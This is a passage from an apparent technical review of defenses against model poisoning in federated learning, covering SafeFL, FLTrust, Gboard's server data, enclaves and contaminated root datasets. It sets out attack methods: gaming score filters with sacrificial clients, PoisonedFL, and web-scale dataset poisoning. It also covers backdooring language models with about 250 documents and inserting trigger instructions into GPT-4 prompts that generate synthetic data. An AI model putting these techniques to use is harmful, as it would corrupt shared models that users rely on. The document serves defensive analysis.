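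The method did much worse on Fashion-MNIST when the clients' data were very non-IID. Even with no attackers, the average-score and clustering filters both ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, and the fixed threshold reached 33%, while plain averaging reached 85%. On very non-IID MNIST data, when 30% of clients had shifted labels, the average-score and clustering filters fell to 11%, while the geometric median kept 98%. These results, from the paper's own tables, contradict Zafar and colleagues' conclusion that their defense consistently maintains high accuracy across datasets and levels of non-IID data.

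### Problems with the thresholds

The average-score filter rejects some clients in any round unless they all score the same. On nearly IID CIFAR-10 data, it rejected 40% of honest clients when there were no attackers but only 4% when 30% of clients were malicious. The attackers' very low scores pulled the average down, so nearly every honest client was above it.

An attacker could exploit this by sacrificing some of its clients. Suppose seven honest clients score 90% and a malicious one scores 75%. The average is 88%, and the server rejects the malicious client. If the attacker adds two clients that score 0%, the average falls to 70.5% and the server accepts the client that scored 75%.

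A fixed threshold avoids this problem but is hard to set. The threshold that worked on MNIST with nearly IID clients accepted only 3% of honest clients on CIFAR-10, and the global model's accuracy stopped at 56%.

### What the generator can test in early rounds

The generator learns to make images that the current global model classifies as intended. A client that returns this model unchanged will therefore get an almost perfect score. In effect, the test measures how far a client's model departs from the labels the global model already gives. This is reasonable late in training, when an honest update should change few labels, but not early on, when it should change many.

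In the first round, the global model has random parameters. The generator can still find images that this model labels "frog", but they have nothing to do with frogs. Training on real photographs wouldn't teach a client's model to reproduce those labels, so honest models may score close to chance, while an attacker that barely changes the global model would score much better.

Zafar and colleagues found that the generator needs the most training in early rounds, because the global model is still changing quickly. They don't discuss whether the resulting images are a fair test. The problem seems to have been small against their attacks when the clients' data were nearly IID, since the average-score filter caught practically every attacker over the whole of training. But the clients with shifted labels multiply their updates by four and those with reversed updates by five, which may change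 even more labels than honest training does.

A stealthier attacker could add a backdoor while preserving the global model's existing predictions. Zafar and colleagues did not test backdoors and list them as future work.

The same weakness may explain the failure on Fashion-MNIST. An honest client whose data is mostly shirts will change the model's predictions for other clothes, and so get a low score. In the run without attackers, the average-score filter accepted only 36% of honest clients. If those were the clients whose models had changed least, the global model would hardly have improved. The paper doesn't investigate the cause.

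SafeFL makes its artificial data from the opening rounds and starts using it only after them. According to Dou and colleagues, each client takes one training step per round, so the CIFAR-10 examples reflect only the first 25 steps. They may capture the broad differences between classes but not what the model learns later. But malicious models still had clearly higher losses in round 750.

### Poisoned models produce poisoned tests

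Both methods take their test data from a model that the clients have trained. If attackers poison that model, they also influence the test.

SafeFL relies on the clustering in its opening rounds for protection, but this clustering can fail when honest clients differ too much. Suppose 30 of 100 clients are malicious and send identical models, while the honest ones split into clusters of 28, 22 and 20 because their data differ. The attackers then form the largest cluster. If this happens in every opening round, the saved models reflect the attackers' training, and the artificial examples reproduce it.

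SafeFL-ML would then favor the attackers, because their models would have the lowest losses. SafeFL-CL might still recover, because it keeps the largest group of clients with similar losses, whether high or low. It could therefore accept the 70 honest clients if their losses were similar. But it would then rely on an honest majority, as Krum and the median do, and the artificial data would no longer be a trusted reference.

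The Uppsala method has no separate opening rounds and retrains its generator every round, so one bad round can make the next round's test unreliable. If shifted labels get into the global model, the generator may produce images that look like a 4 but are labeled 5. The test would then reject models from honest clients and accept those from malicious ones. The server has no outside data to correct the error.

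A backdoor could enter the test in the same way. Suppose the global model classifies any picture with a green stripe as a truck. A generator trained to produce trucks may learn to add a green stripe, because that is the easiest way to get the "truck" label. The server would then mark down every honest client's model that ignores the stripe.

This danger also exists in data-free distillation, in which a "student" model learns to copy a "teacher" model's outputs on generated inputs. If the teacher has a backdoor and the inputs trigger it, the student can learn the backdoor too. The damage would be greater in federated learning, because the server would also use the poisoned images to decide which clients can influence the next global model.

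### Attackers can build the same test

The server has to send the global model to its clients, including the malicious ones. In SafeFL's main experiments, every client receives every global model, so an attacker could save the same 25 models and distill its own 100 examples. These examples would not be identical to the server's because the process includes random choices, but the attacker could still use them to train a malicious model whose loss stays close to that of an honest client's model. Against the Uppsala method, the attacker would need only the latest global model and its own generator.

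Huang and colleagues have shown that attackers can generate training images from a global model, but neither of the two papers on these defenses describes an attacker who uses a copy of the server's test. SafeFL's adaptive attack assumes full knowledge of the defense but follows a general method from earlier work, and Zafar and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for future research.

An attacker can also learn a lot from global models without reconstructing any data. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) describes PoisonedFL, an attack that uses fake clients, such as simulated Android phones running on a laptop. The attack needs no real training data and no knowledge of the server's defense.

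At the start, the attacker randomly decides whether to push each parameter up or down, and it keeps to this choice in every round. An update from a fake client has the form

g = λ · (v × s)

where s contains a +1 or −1 for each parameter, v sets the relative size of each change, λ sets the overall size, and × multiplies the two lists entry by entry. To choose v, the attacker takes the difference between the last two global models and subtracts an estimate of its own contribution. This shows roughly how much honest clients are changing each parameter. The attacker also checks whether the global model has moved in the chosen direction over the past 50 rounds. If not, it assumes that the server is filtering its updates and multiplies a factor in λ by 0.7.

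Small malicious updates in the same direction add up over many rounds, even when a defense weakens each one. With one fake client for every five genuine ones, PoisonedFL raised FLTrust's error from 3% to 89% on MNIST and from 35% to 89% on CIFAR-10. In Cao and colleagues' own tests on MNIST with a well-matched root dataset, a fully informed attacker raised the error to only 4–6%. That attacker optimized each round separately, so those tests did not cover attacks that keep the same direction across rounds.

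Xie and colleagues did not test SafeFL or the Uppsala method. Their attack moves the global model in a direction unrelated to the data, so the loss on artificial examples might expose it. But the attacker would notice that the model was no longer moving as planned and would send smaller updates.

In a system with millions of phones, an attacker would see fewer of the global models. If it controlled one phone in a thousand and each round used 500 random phones, at least one of its phones would be selected in about 39% of rounds. It would receive about ten of the first 25 global models, which might be enough to build a rough copy of SafeFL's test.

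### Better reconstruction reveals more

Model inversion uses a trained model to recover inputs that resemble its training data, and researchers usually study it as an attack on privacy. In the example with one parameter, the third saved model narrowed the possible training data to a single example and its mirror image. A neural network is far harder to invert, but there too, a longer or more detailed record of training can make the artificial examples a better test and also reveal more about the real ones.

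Zafar and colleagues say their images don't expose client data, because the generator isn't trained on real examples and its output need not look realistic. They don't measure this. If the global model has learned to recognize faces from clients' photographs, an image it confidently classifies as "Anna" could still show some of her features, much like FedGuard's samples.

Dou and colleagues acknowledge that storing and using several global models may expose sensitive information. They suggest that clients add random noise to their models before sending them, and tested this on CIFAR-10. The table gives detection figures for the adaptive attack and accuracy figures for training without attackers.

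| Noise level | SafeFL-CL detection accuracy | SafeFL-CL model accuracy | Plain averaging model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 84% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 83% | 81% |
| 1 | 0.89 | 79% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 69% | 70% |

The SafeFL paper says that accuracy with noise stays close to that of plain averaging without noise. That is true at a noise level of 0.5 but not at 2, where SafeFL-CL is 16 points lower. The paper also gives no epsilon and doesn't test how much private information the artificial examples reveal, so its table shows how much accuracy is lost to the noise but not how much privacy is gained.

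The reconstruction gives the server no new information, because the server already has the global models. It also has each client's individual update, which can reveal more about that client than the global models do. But turning a model into pictures makes private details easier to see, copy and keep. The operator would be storing a dataset derived from users' data after promising not to collect their data.

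Training the global models with differential privacy would be a cleaner solution, because the privacy guarantee would also cover the artificial images. But the guarantee would not cover the individual updates that the server scores, and differential privacy would hide rare kinds of data, as it does in private voting.

### Rounds with few clients

SafeFL's main experiments are very unlike a phone system, where a client may take part only once. Dou and colleagues also tested rounds in which the server selected only 20 of the 100 clients. Under the Trim attack, SafeFL-CL's detection accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.92, compared with 0.93 for FLTrust. Under the adaptive attack, it was 0.94, compared with 0.73 for FLTrust.

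This is encouraging, though each client still took part in one round in five on average. Neither method needs a particular client to return, because the test data come from the global model. In that respect they suit phones better than DiverseFL, which needs a sample from every client. But both methods score individual models, so they conflict with ordinary secure aggregation.

The server does the extra computation. Gboard's early training took about two minutes per round. The Uppsala method would have to train a generator in roughly that time, though it could do so while the phones were training. SafeFL reconstructs its data only once. In the experiments, it needed up to 22 gigabytes of extra storage, which is little for a data center.

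Neither paper tests text, which is harder to optimize than images because the server can't change a word by a small amount, as it can a pixel. It could instead adjust the lists of numbers that the model uses to represent words, but staff could not read the resulting examples to check for poisoning.

A keyboard model also has thousands of possible next words, many more than SafeFL's 100 examples. The shortage may matter less for catching crude attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 100 examples for 200 classes, SafeFL-CL's detection accuracy was at least 0.94 in the main tests. But with so few examples, the server could easily miss a backdoor with a rare trigger phrase.

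## What a deployed system keeps on its server: Google's Gboard keyboard

Over the years, the text Google has kept on its own servers for training Gboard's models has included snippets from users who agreed to share them, web pages, and conversations written by language models. Google used this text to develop, pretrain and compare models. Its published papers don't describe using any of it to score updates from individual phones, and secure aggregation makes such scoring impossible wherever Google applies it.

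### Logged sentences and web text

*Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* compares a next-word model trained on phones with an identical model trained on Google's servers. The server's text came from Gboard users in the United States who had opted to share snippets of what they typed in Google apps. Google logged only short phrases, collected them infrequently from each person, and removed personal identifiers. It trained the server model on about 7.5 billion sentences, averaging 4.1 words, and kept two other samples of 25,000 sentences for testing and evaluation.

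Either sample would make an unusually good root dataset. The sentences are real typing from consenting users, and there are 250 times as many as FLTrust uses by default. But they differ from the text on phones. Web input made up 35% of the logs but 5% of the phone text. Social media apps supplied 16% of the phone text and had no category of their own in the logs.

The table shows how often each model's top suggestion was the word the user typed. The live figures are lower partly because people often open the keyboard without typing anything.

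| Where Google measured | Older word-count model | Trained on server logs | Trained on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged sentences on the server | 13.0% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Text stored on phones | 12.5% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Live use | 5.24% | 5.76% | 5.82% |

On the server's sentences, the two neural models performed almost equally well. On phones, the federated model was better by 0.8 points, although the margins of error were 0.5 and 0.3 points. The live experiment confirmed that it was slightly better. If Google had relied on its 25,000 logged sentences, it would have had no reason to prefer the better model. A single phone's update changes a model far less than a whole training run does, so these sentences would probably be even less useful for ranking updates by accuracy.

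Google also keeps proxy data for simulations. Bonawitz and colleagues describe engineers testing a training task on cloud machines that emulate phones and run the same code. They sometimes also use these simulations to choose settings such as the learning rate, or to pretrain a model before real phones refine it. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) warns that the most important factor in such a simulation is how engineers divide the data among the simulated clients. Results from clients with IID data may not carry over to real ones. Wikipedia text, for example, does not come divided among people who each type in their own way.

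### Conversations written by a language model

By 2024, Gboard's production models were first trained on C4, a public 782-gigabyte collection of more than 360 million web passages. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to make this text more like what people type on phones. They worked at Google but had no access to users' typing, so they relied on common sense and PaLM 2-S, a Google language model.

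The language model first classified each passage by whether people were likely to discuss its topic on their phones. For example, it kept a post about finishing a season of *The Wire* and dropped an Indian train timetable. This filtering left 136 gigabytes of text. The model then wrote conversations from scratch. Each prompt specified an age, gender, time of day, date and chat app, and the model generated the message's recipient and topic.

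These conversations contained only 79% of the words in the keyboard's vocabulary. Wu and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite some of the selected web passages as chats, and these chats covered 99%. Together, the two kinds of chat totaled 29 gigabytes.

To test how realistic each dataset was, Google researchers trained a small keyboard model on it and sent the model to phones, which measured how often it correctly predicted the user's next word.

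| Training text | Size | Accuracy on US phones | Accuracy on Indian phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All web passages | 782 GB | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| Selected web passages | 136 GB | 14.3% | 4.9% |
| Chats | 29 GB | 13.1% | 4.0% |
| Selected passages and chats | 166 GB | 14.5% | 5.3% |

The combined dataset improved accuracy over the unfiltered web text by 23% in the United States and 19% in India. But in India, the chats alone did worse than the unfiltered web text. Wu and colleagues suggest naming the country in the prompts. Staff reading the chats might not have noticed anything wrong, so a provider that used them as trusted data without testing them on phones could easily have missed the problem.

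The US model pretrained on the combined dataset reached 17% accuracy after about 600 rounds of private federated training, compared with 1,100 for the model pretrained on all of C4. In live use, the share of words that people went back and changed fell by 0.64% in the United States but only 0.05% in India.

Wu and colleagues then used the finished federated model to select the most realistic text. For each passage x, they compared the average log-probability of its words before and after training on phones, and kept the passage only if

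log p_after(x) ≥ log p_before(x)

Google also dropped passages that had too many unknown words or a low score from the finished federated model. This filter has a similar purpose to Apple's private votes, but it needs no extra work on phones. It doesn't weaken privacy further, because the federated model already has a differential privacy guarantee. The filter kept 52% of the chats but only 12% of the selected web passages. A model trained on the remaining 32 gigabytes reached 15.1% accuracy in the United States.

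Wu and colleagues mention server-side evaluation as another possible use for their generated text. It would be a plausible source of trusted sentences, since it contains nobody's private messages and staff can read it. However, 15.1% is below the 17% that federated training reached, so the generated text is missing some of what people type. The last filter also depends on a model trained by clients, so an attacker could indirectly influence the selection.

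### Matching test scores to live results

*Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make skewed data more realistic without reading users' text, and applies it to proofreading. Google's Gemini model adds typical mistakes to synthetic phone messages, producing pairs of faulty and correct sentences. Google uses these pairs to evaluate and improve proofreading models.

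Zhang and colleagues correct the mix by giving some sentences more weight than others. They choose the weights so that models' scores on the dataset predict how the same models performed in live experiments. Small models trained privately on phones help by scoring how typical each sentence is. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that the reweighted data helped fine-tune Gboard's proofreading model.

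The same idea could improve a root dataset. If trusted sentences about sport predicted live results badly and sentences about family predicted them well, the provider could give the family sentences more weight without reading any messages. But Zhang and colleagues had only a handful of live results, and many sets of weights could fit so few. Live experiments also compare whole models, so they can't show directly whether the weights are right for judging one phone's update.

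### The employees who supposedly typed a root dataset

For their claim that Google's employees typed a root dataset on Gboard, Cao and colleagues cite only Google's 2017 announcement of federated learning.

The announcement, *Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017), does not support this, because it doesn't mention employees typing or any dataset for checking updates. It describes a test in which phones learned when to suggest a search query, and mentions next-word prediction only as something Google hoped to improve later. McMahan and Ramage also say that secure aggregation, which Google was then preparing for production, prevents anyone from inspecting a single phone's update before averaging, but FLTrust has to inspect every phone's update.

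Google's staff do make some data for Gboard. Bonawitz and colleagues say that engineers supply test examples for each training task to check that the code works. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) mentions language experts who helped refine the keyboard's dictionaries, which are word lists, not sample sentences. Google may also have collected employees' typing without publishing it. Without evidence of that, Gboard is not an example of a provider that easily obtained a clean root dataset.

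### Testing a model before release

Google validates Gboard's models mainly on users' phones. Before a training task can run on phones, it must be built from peer-reviewed code and pass automated tests in simulation and on an Android emulator (Bonawitz et al.). These checks catch software faults but don't detect poisoned updates.

During training, the server sends the current global model to phones that only evaluate it. Each phone measures the model's accuracy on its owner's text and returns the result, and the server combines the results into summaries such as an average. Wu and colleagues evaluated their pretrained models in three runs, each lasting a day and covering more than 100,000 phones. They used a separate group of phones to follow the models' progress during federated training.

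Users don't see a model's predictions while it is in training. Once training is finished, Google compares the model with the current one in a live experiment on a subset of users. For Google's latest English model, Daly and colleagues put each version on 3.5 million devices and measured how fast people typed and how often they changed words.

This is a strong defense against attacks that make a model worse for everyone. In Wu's evaluations on US phones, accuracy typically varied by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points between runs, so Google would almost certainly notice an attack that lowered accuracy from 14.5% to 14.0%.

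A backdoor is much harder to catch. Suppose it changes the model's suggestion after a phrase that precedes one typed word in a million. Even if all those suggestions are wrong, average accuracy falls by at most 0.0001 percentage points, hundreds of times less than the normal variation. The phones that evaluate the model may well contain the phrase, but its effect on the average is too small to notice.

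The tests also can't identify which phones caused a bad result. If a finished model performs badly, Google can refuse to release it, but may have lost weeks of training. The server saves the combined model after every round, so engineers could go back to an earlier version, but they still wouldn't know which phones to exclude when training resumed.

### Why secure aggregation rules out scoring

In the 2018 next-word experiment, users had to trust Google not to examine individual updates. The server processed each update in memory and discarded it right after adding it to the total. It could technically have scored each update, but that would have meant examining it. Suliman and Leith later showed that this trust mattered, because their attack could recover typed words from updates even when the phone added noise.

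Secure aggregation removes the need for that trust by hiding each update from the server. Federated averaging and evaluation on phones still work because they need only sums (an average accuracy is a sum divided by a count). A trust score can't be computed from those sums alone because it depends on an individual client's update.

In the toy example with three phones, the honest updates were (3, 4) and (5, 0), and the malicious one was (−12, −5). Under secure aggregation, the server would receive only their sum, (−4, −1). The cosine between this sum and the server's reference update, (4, 3), is −0.92, so the server could detect a problem but not identify which phone caused it. Rejecting the sum would also discard both honest updates.

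A subtle attack would not make the sum look suspicious. If 299 phones send (3, 4, 0) and one sends (3, 4, 5), the average is (3, 4, 0.017). The third component, which carries the backdoor, is small in any one round, but the server cannot remove it and an attacker can add more in later rounds.

Bonawitz's system divides a large round into groups and applies secure aggregation within each group. The server then adds the group sums without secure aggregation, so it can see each group's sum but not the individual updates. It could compare each sum with a reference update and drop the bad groups.

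This would work best with very few attackers. Suppose a round has 500 phones in five groups of 100, and five phones are malicious. If the server assigns phones to groups at random, an average of only 1.6 groups will contain no attacker. Dropping every affected group would waste about two thirds of the honest phones' work. Smaller groups would waste less but give each user less privacy.

### Confidential computing in 2026

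An enclave could avoid this conflict. The program inside can examine contributions one at a time, while the operator sees only the final result with noise added. DiverseFL already uses an enclave to check clients, but it relies on samples they upload in advance.

Google first used this approach in Gboard to find common words missing from its dictionaries. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that it found 3,600 Indonesian words in two days, with an epsilon of about 1.1 per device per week. The previous method had a weaker guarantee against a server that looked at individual reports, with an epsilon of 10 per device per day. A provider could also use such a list to find common words that never appear in its trusted sentences.

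In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* still described analytics as the main production use of Google's enclave system and model training as a promising next step. By September 2026, Daly and colleagues had put training into production.

A phone in the new system first receives an encryption key and an access policy, which lists the exact programs allowed to process the phone's data. It checks that the policy and the key service's software appear in a public log, then encrypts its training examples and uploads them. The key service, which *Confidential Federated Computations* calls a ledger, gives a decryption key only to an enclave that proves it is running an approved program. The ledger later deletes the keys, after which nobody can decrypt the uploads.

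For a Japanese model, the old system used data over 38 days from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Phones that were often available, or available at unpopular hours, no longer had more influence than others.

In the live experiment, an English model trained in enclaves performed about as well as the production model. Its privacy budget, which limits how much training can reveal about each user, was a third as large. Training took three weeks instead of two months. So far, Google has used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters, enough for a small keyboard model but far fewer than a modern chatbot has.

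### How an enclave could score each phone

Moving training into the enclave makes model poisoning harder even without trusted data, because Google's program computes each update from the text a phone uploads. An attacker who wants the update (3, 4, 5) has to find sentences that produce it. Attackers can no longer simply reverse or enlarge an update, though they can still upload misleading text.

Daly and colleagues don't describe any scoring of individual contributions, but their system could support it because the program can load extra information from the operator while it runs. Google could supply 100 trusted sentences. In each round, the program could compute a reference update from them and weight every phone's update by its cosine similarity to the reference. The trusted sentences could stay hidden from attackers even though the program's code is published.

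Scoring would also have to preserve differential privacy. If the program caps the length of every update at C, adding or removing one phone changes the total by at most C, and the noise can be set in proportion to C. That limit still holds if each phone's weight is between 0 and 1 and depends only on its own data, the current model and the trusted sentences.

FLTrust doesn't quite meet this condition. It divides by the sum of all the trust scores, so one phone's score affects the weight of every other phone. Dividing by a fixed number would solve this. Rules that compare phones with each other need larger changes. If the server accepts phones with a loss below the median, adding one phone can shift the median and change whether another is accepted. The total can then change by 2C, which requires twice as much noise for the same guarantee. A filter based on the average score is worse, since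 one extreme score could shift the average enough to change whether many phones are accepted.

An enclave could also examine the text itself. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a language model that runs in an enclave and answers questions such as what topic people are discussing. Google uses it to study its Recorder app for Pixel phones and releases only noisy totals. A similar model could look for uploads that repeat the same advertisement hundreds of times, although Google hasn't reported trying this.

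These checks would create a new problem for the dialect writer. If the program gave everyone in one region a low score, Google could not see which phones the program had rejected or read their sentences to find out why. Google could have the program release noisy rejection counts by region, but this would use some of the privacy budget.

Google is also developing a design in which even the enclave cannot see individual contributions. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, combine enclaves with a new form of secure aggregation that needs only one message from each contributing phone. They do this because researchers keep finding ways to extract information from enclaves by observing them from outside. An attacker who breaches the enclave in this design still cannot read any one person's data. Google is applying the design to analytics for Android's safety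 features. If Google adopted the same protection for Gboard's training, it would again be unable to score individual phones.

### How many phones an attacker could control

The value of scoring also depends on how many attackers there are. Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with up to 95% malicious clients, and many other experiments use 20% to 60%. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), two of whom worked at Google, argue that such high shares are unrealistic for production systems. They consider up to 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning, which is harder because the attacker has to take control of the training software on each device.

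They found that with shares this small, attacks meant to lower overall accuracy did little damage, even when the server used only a simple defense such as limiting the length of each update. Differential privacy already requires such a limit, and according to Xu and Zhang, every Gboard production model trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee by July 2025. But under secure aggregation, the server can't check whether a modified phone has respected the limit, whereas a program in an enclave can apply it to every update.

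The next table shows what these shares would mean for Gboard. The populations are Wu and colleagues' estimates of available devices, 13 million in the United States and 8 million in India. The last column assumes rounds of 6,500 devices, the size Daly and colleagues used.

| Malicious share | Phones in the US | Phones in India | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,300 | 800 | 0.65 |
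| 0.1% | 13,000 | 8,000 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 2.6 million | 1.6 million | 1,300 |

Researchers who study fake clients object that an attacker does not need to break into anyone's phone. The simulated phones that Xie and colleagues propose for PoisonedFL would make it much cheaper to control a large share of clients, but only if they passed attestation, Android's check for genuine devices. Otherwise the attacker would need real phones.

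A well-funded attacker could buy 800 phones but could hardly buy 1.6 million. The smaller figure is therefore more realistic for Gboard, unless someone manages to fake attestation or takes over a popular app. Smaller languages are easier targets, because the same 800 phones would make up 1% of a population of 80,000.

A small share of malicious phones might still be enough to plant a backdoor, a kind of attack Shejwalkar and colleagues did not focus on. A single attacker was enough in the Reddit simulation, though limiting the size of updates would force an attacker to use more phones or more rounds. For Gboard, a test that detects a few attackers who use a rare trigger phrase would be more useful than one that withstands a malicious majority.

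### Hospitals with a common test set

A few institutions that know each other can set up validation in ways that Google can't. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, on scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites. They kept some sites' scans out of training and tested the shared model on them. The federated model was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumor that surgeons can target.

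The held-out scans tested the combined model, as held-out phones do for Gboard. But a group of hospitals could also agree to let the coordinator use such scans to test each member's update. Specialists can check the outlines, contracts can limit who sees the images, and the same test set remains useful for every round. If one hospital's update did badly, the coordinator could ask its staff whether they had changed scanners or mislabeled a batch, which Google can't do with the owner of an anonymous phone.

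Hospitals can also prove more about how they trained. Daly and colleagues describe OpenFL, a system from Intel designed to run training inside enclaves at the participating institutions. The server can check which code produced an update before accepting it but, as with DiverseFL's enclave, the proof does not cover the data. *Confidential Federated Computations* says that such enclaves are not widely available on phones.

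## When the trusted data is itself poisoned

Cao and colleagues accept that a poisoned root dataset may defeat FLTrust. They say this could happen if the provider collects the examples from the internet or an insider tampers with them. Malicious volunteers, poisoned decoders and a poisoned global model can contaminate other kinds of trusted data. Random errors mostly make the server's test less accurate, but a few examples chosen by an attacker can bias the test toward that attacker's updates.

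### What one bad example in 100 can do

FLTrust's reference update is roughly the average pull of the root examples, where an example's pull is the parameter change that would make the model fit it better. Suppose k of 100 examples contain a backdoor's trigger and the attacker's label. They pull at right angles to the clean examples, because the backdoor's parameters don't affect ordinary inputs. If each bad example pulls r times as hard as the clean examples do on average, the reference turns towards the backdoor by an angle θ, where

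tan θ = r·k / (100 − k)

For the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the global model gives an example's label, the strength of a pull is roughly proportional to 1 − p. Early in training, the model gives clean labels and the attacker's label similar probabilities, so r is close to 1. Later it may give clean labels a probability of 98% and the attacker's label almost 0. The pulls are then about 0.02 and 1, which makes r about 50.

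| Bad examples among 100 | Turn at r = 1 | Turn at r = 10 | Turn at r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6° | 6° | 27° |
| 5 | 3° | 28° | 69° |
| 10 | 6° | 48° | 80° |

In the toy example, an attacker copied the honest update (3, 4, 0) and added a backdoor to get (3, 4, 5). Against the clean reference (4, 3, 0), the honest update scored 0.96 and the malicious one 0.68. One trigger example with r = 50 changes the reference to about (4, 3, 2.5). The honest update then scores 0.86 and the malicious one 0.92. For the malicious update to score higher than the honest one, the attacker would need four trigger examples at r = 10 and 29 at r = 1.

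The accuracy test has the same weakness. The two clients had tied at 17 correct sentences out of 100. If one of the other sentences contained the trigger phrase followed by the attacker's word, the malicious client would score 18.

Wrong labels without a trigger are less dangerous in a simple model. Suppose there are two classes, every example pulls on the same parameter, and the model gives the right answer a probability of p. Each clean example pulls forwards with strength 1 − p and each mislabeled one pulls backwards with strength p, so the total is

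(100 − k)·(1 − p) − k·p = 100·(1 − p) − k

With two mislabeled examples, the reference reverses direction once the model is more than 98% confident. The server then rewards clients that flipped their labels until the model's confidence falls below 98% and the reference switches back, so the bad labels limit the model's confidence without ruining the model.

How the server uses the data also matters. FLTrust leaves the reference out of the average, so a poisoned root dataset can only promote backdoors that clients send. The attacker has to control some clients as well. Mai's server trains the global model on its own data, which would let a backdoor in without any malicious client. BR-DRAG mixes the reference r into every client's update g:

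v = (1 − λ)·(|r|/|g|)·g + λ·r, where λ = c·(1 − cos(g, r))

Xiao and colleagues set c to 0.5 in their tests with attackers. An update at right angles to the reference therefore gets λ = 0.5, and half of what the server adds for that client comes from the root dataset.

### The chance of drawing a bad example

If a share q of a source is poisoned, n random examples include at least one bad one with probability

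1 − (1 − q)^n

The table applies this to the sizes of three trusted datasets: FLTrust's 100 examples, Mai's 900 and BR-DRAG's 3,000.

| Share of the source that is poisoned | 100 examples | 900 examples | 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 59% | 95% |
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A small dataset is more likely to be completely clean, but each bad example in it has more influence. If 0.1% of the source is poisoned, a set of 3,000 examples will contain about three bad ones, or 0.1%. A set of 100 will usually contain none, but about one time in ten it will contain at least one, which is 1% of the set or more.

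The server could also draw a new set of 100 examples every round. It would then use a bad example in about 285 of 3,000 rounds, whereas keeping one set carries a 10% risk of using a bad example in all 3,000. Honest updates gradually overwrote the backdoor in the Reddit simulation, so occasional bad rounds may do less harm than a permanently bad reference set. But the new sets would contain 300,000 sentences in total, too many to check by hand.

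These probabilities assume that the provider samples at random. An insider can simply add as many bad examples as the attack needs.

### How public sources become contaminated

Carlini and colleagues describe two attacks on public datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. In a split-view attack, the attacker buys expired domains on the list and puts different content there, so users download something the dataset's creators never saw. A frontrunning attack targets sources such as Wikipedia, which people download as periodic snapshots. The attacker edits pages shortly before a snapshot, so the snapshot includes the edit even if volunteers soon undo it. Carlini and colleagues found that attackers could use these attacks to poison a substantial part of real datasets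 at a reasonable cost.

A provider can detect replaced files if the dataset's creators published each file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes when the file does. Hashes don't help with files that were already bad when the creators collected them. For snapshots, the provider can compare its chosen passages with later versions of the same pages, which is easy for 100 passages.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could backdoor language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models had trained on much more clean text, but this did not protect them.

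For trusted data, though, the share of poisoned documents still matters. If 250 of C4's 360 million passages were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would have about a 0.007% chance of including at least one of them. The risk is much higher if the provider searches for a narrow topic. If 10,000 passages covered that topic and included all 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 100 from those passages would have a 92% chance of including at least one.

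The result is more worrying for a provider that uses a language model to write its trusted sentences. The model may have a backdoor, and enlarging its training set would not remove the backdoor. But a backdoored model normally writes ordinary text unless the prompt contains the trigger, and a provider asking for chat messages is unlikely to include the trigger by accident. An attacker who can change the prompts is a bigger threat because they could add it deliberately.

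### Experiments with contaminated server data

*Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024) tested an attacker with access to the prompts. The server asks GPT-4 or the image generator DALL-E for 10,000 synthetic examples, and the attacker inserts an instruction to add a trigger to some of them and label those as the target class. The server pretrains the global model on these examples and also uses them in every round to transfer what the clients' models have learned into the global model.

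When 20% of the examples from each non-target class contained triggers, the attack success rate averaged about 90% on images, and accuracy on clean images barely changed. In one CIFAR-10 test with 100 clients, the rate was 96%, compared with 4% for an ordinary backdoor attack by a malicious client. Seven defenses did little to stop the attack. Most of them look for unusual client updates, but here every client was honest. The most effective defense, which removed suspicious neurons after training, still left the success rate above 60% in the image tests.

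Li and colleagues also tested the two uses of the poisoned data separately. When the server used it only for pretraining, the clients' clean data gradually reduced the attack's success rate to about 10%. When the server used it only in the later rounds, the success rate took 40 rounds to reach 80%. Poisoned trusted data could pose a similar risk, because a server also uses trusted data in every round. But the server in these tests trained on the poisoned examples, which affects the model more directly than using them to score clients.

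Xiao and colleagues mixed noise-corrupted samples into the 3,000 root images that BR-DRAG uses for its reference. Accuracy fell when these samples made up between 2.5% and 10% of the images. With 5% corrupted, BR-DRAG was about as accurate as FLTrust with a clean root dataset. Xiao and colleagues present this as evidence of resilience, but it also means that 150 corrupted images were enough to eliminate BR-DRAG's accuracy advantage over FLTrust.

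Noise is also a mild form of contamination. If 150 bad images pull in random directions, their pulls mostly cancel, and the total is only about 12 times a single pull (the square root of 150), compared with up to 150 times if they all carry the same trigger. Neither experiment puts trigger examples into a root dataset that the server uses only for scoring, so neither tests the 27-degree turn calculated from the simple model.

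### How other defenses fail

Better evidence comes from outside federated learning. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) took five defenses that use a small set of supposedly clean data to protect ordinary training, and put bad examples into that set.

| Defense | Bad examples in the set | Measure | With a clean set | With the contaminated set | Without the defense, or by chance |
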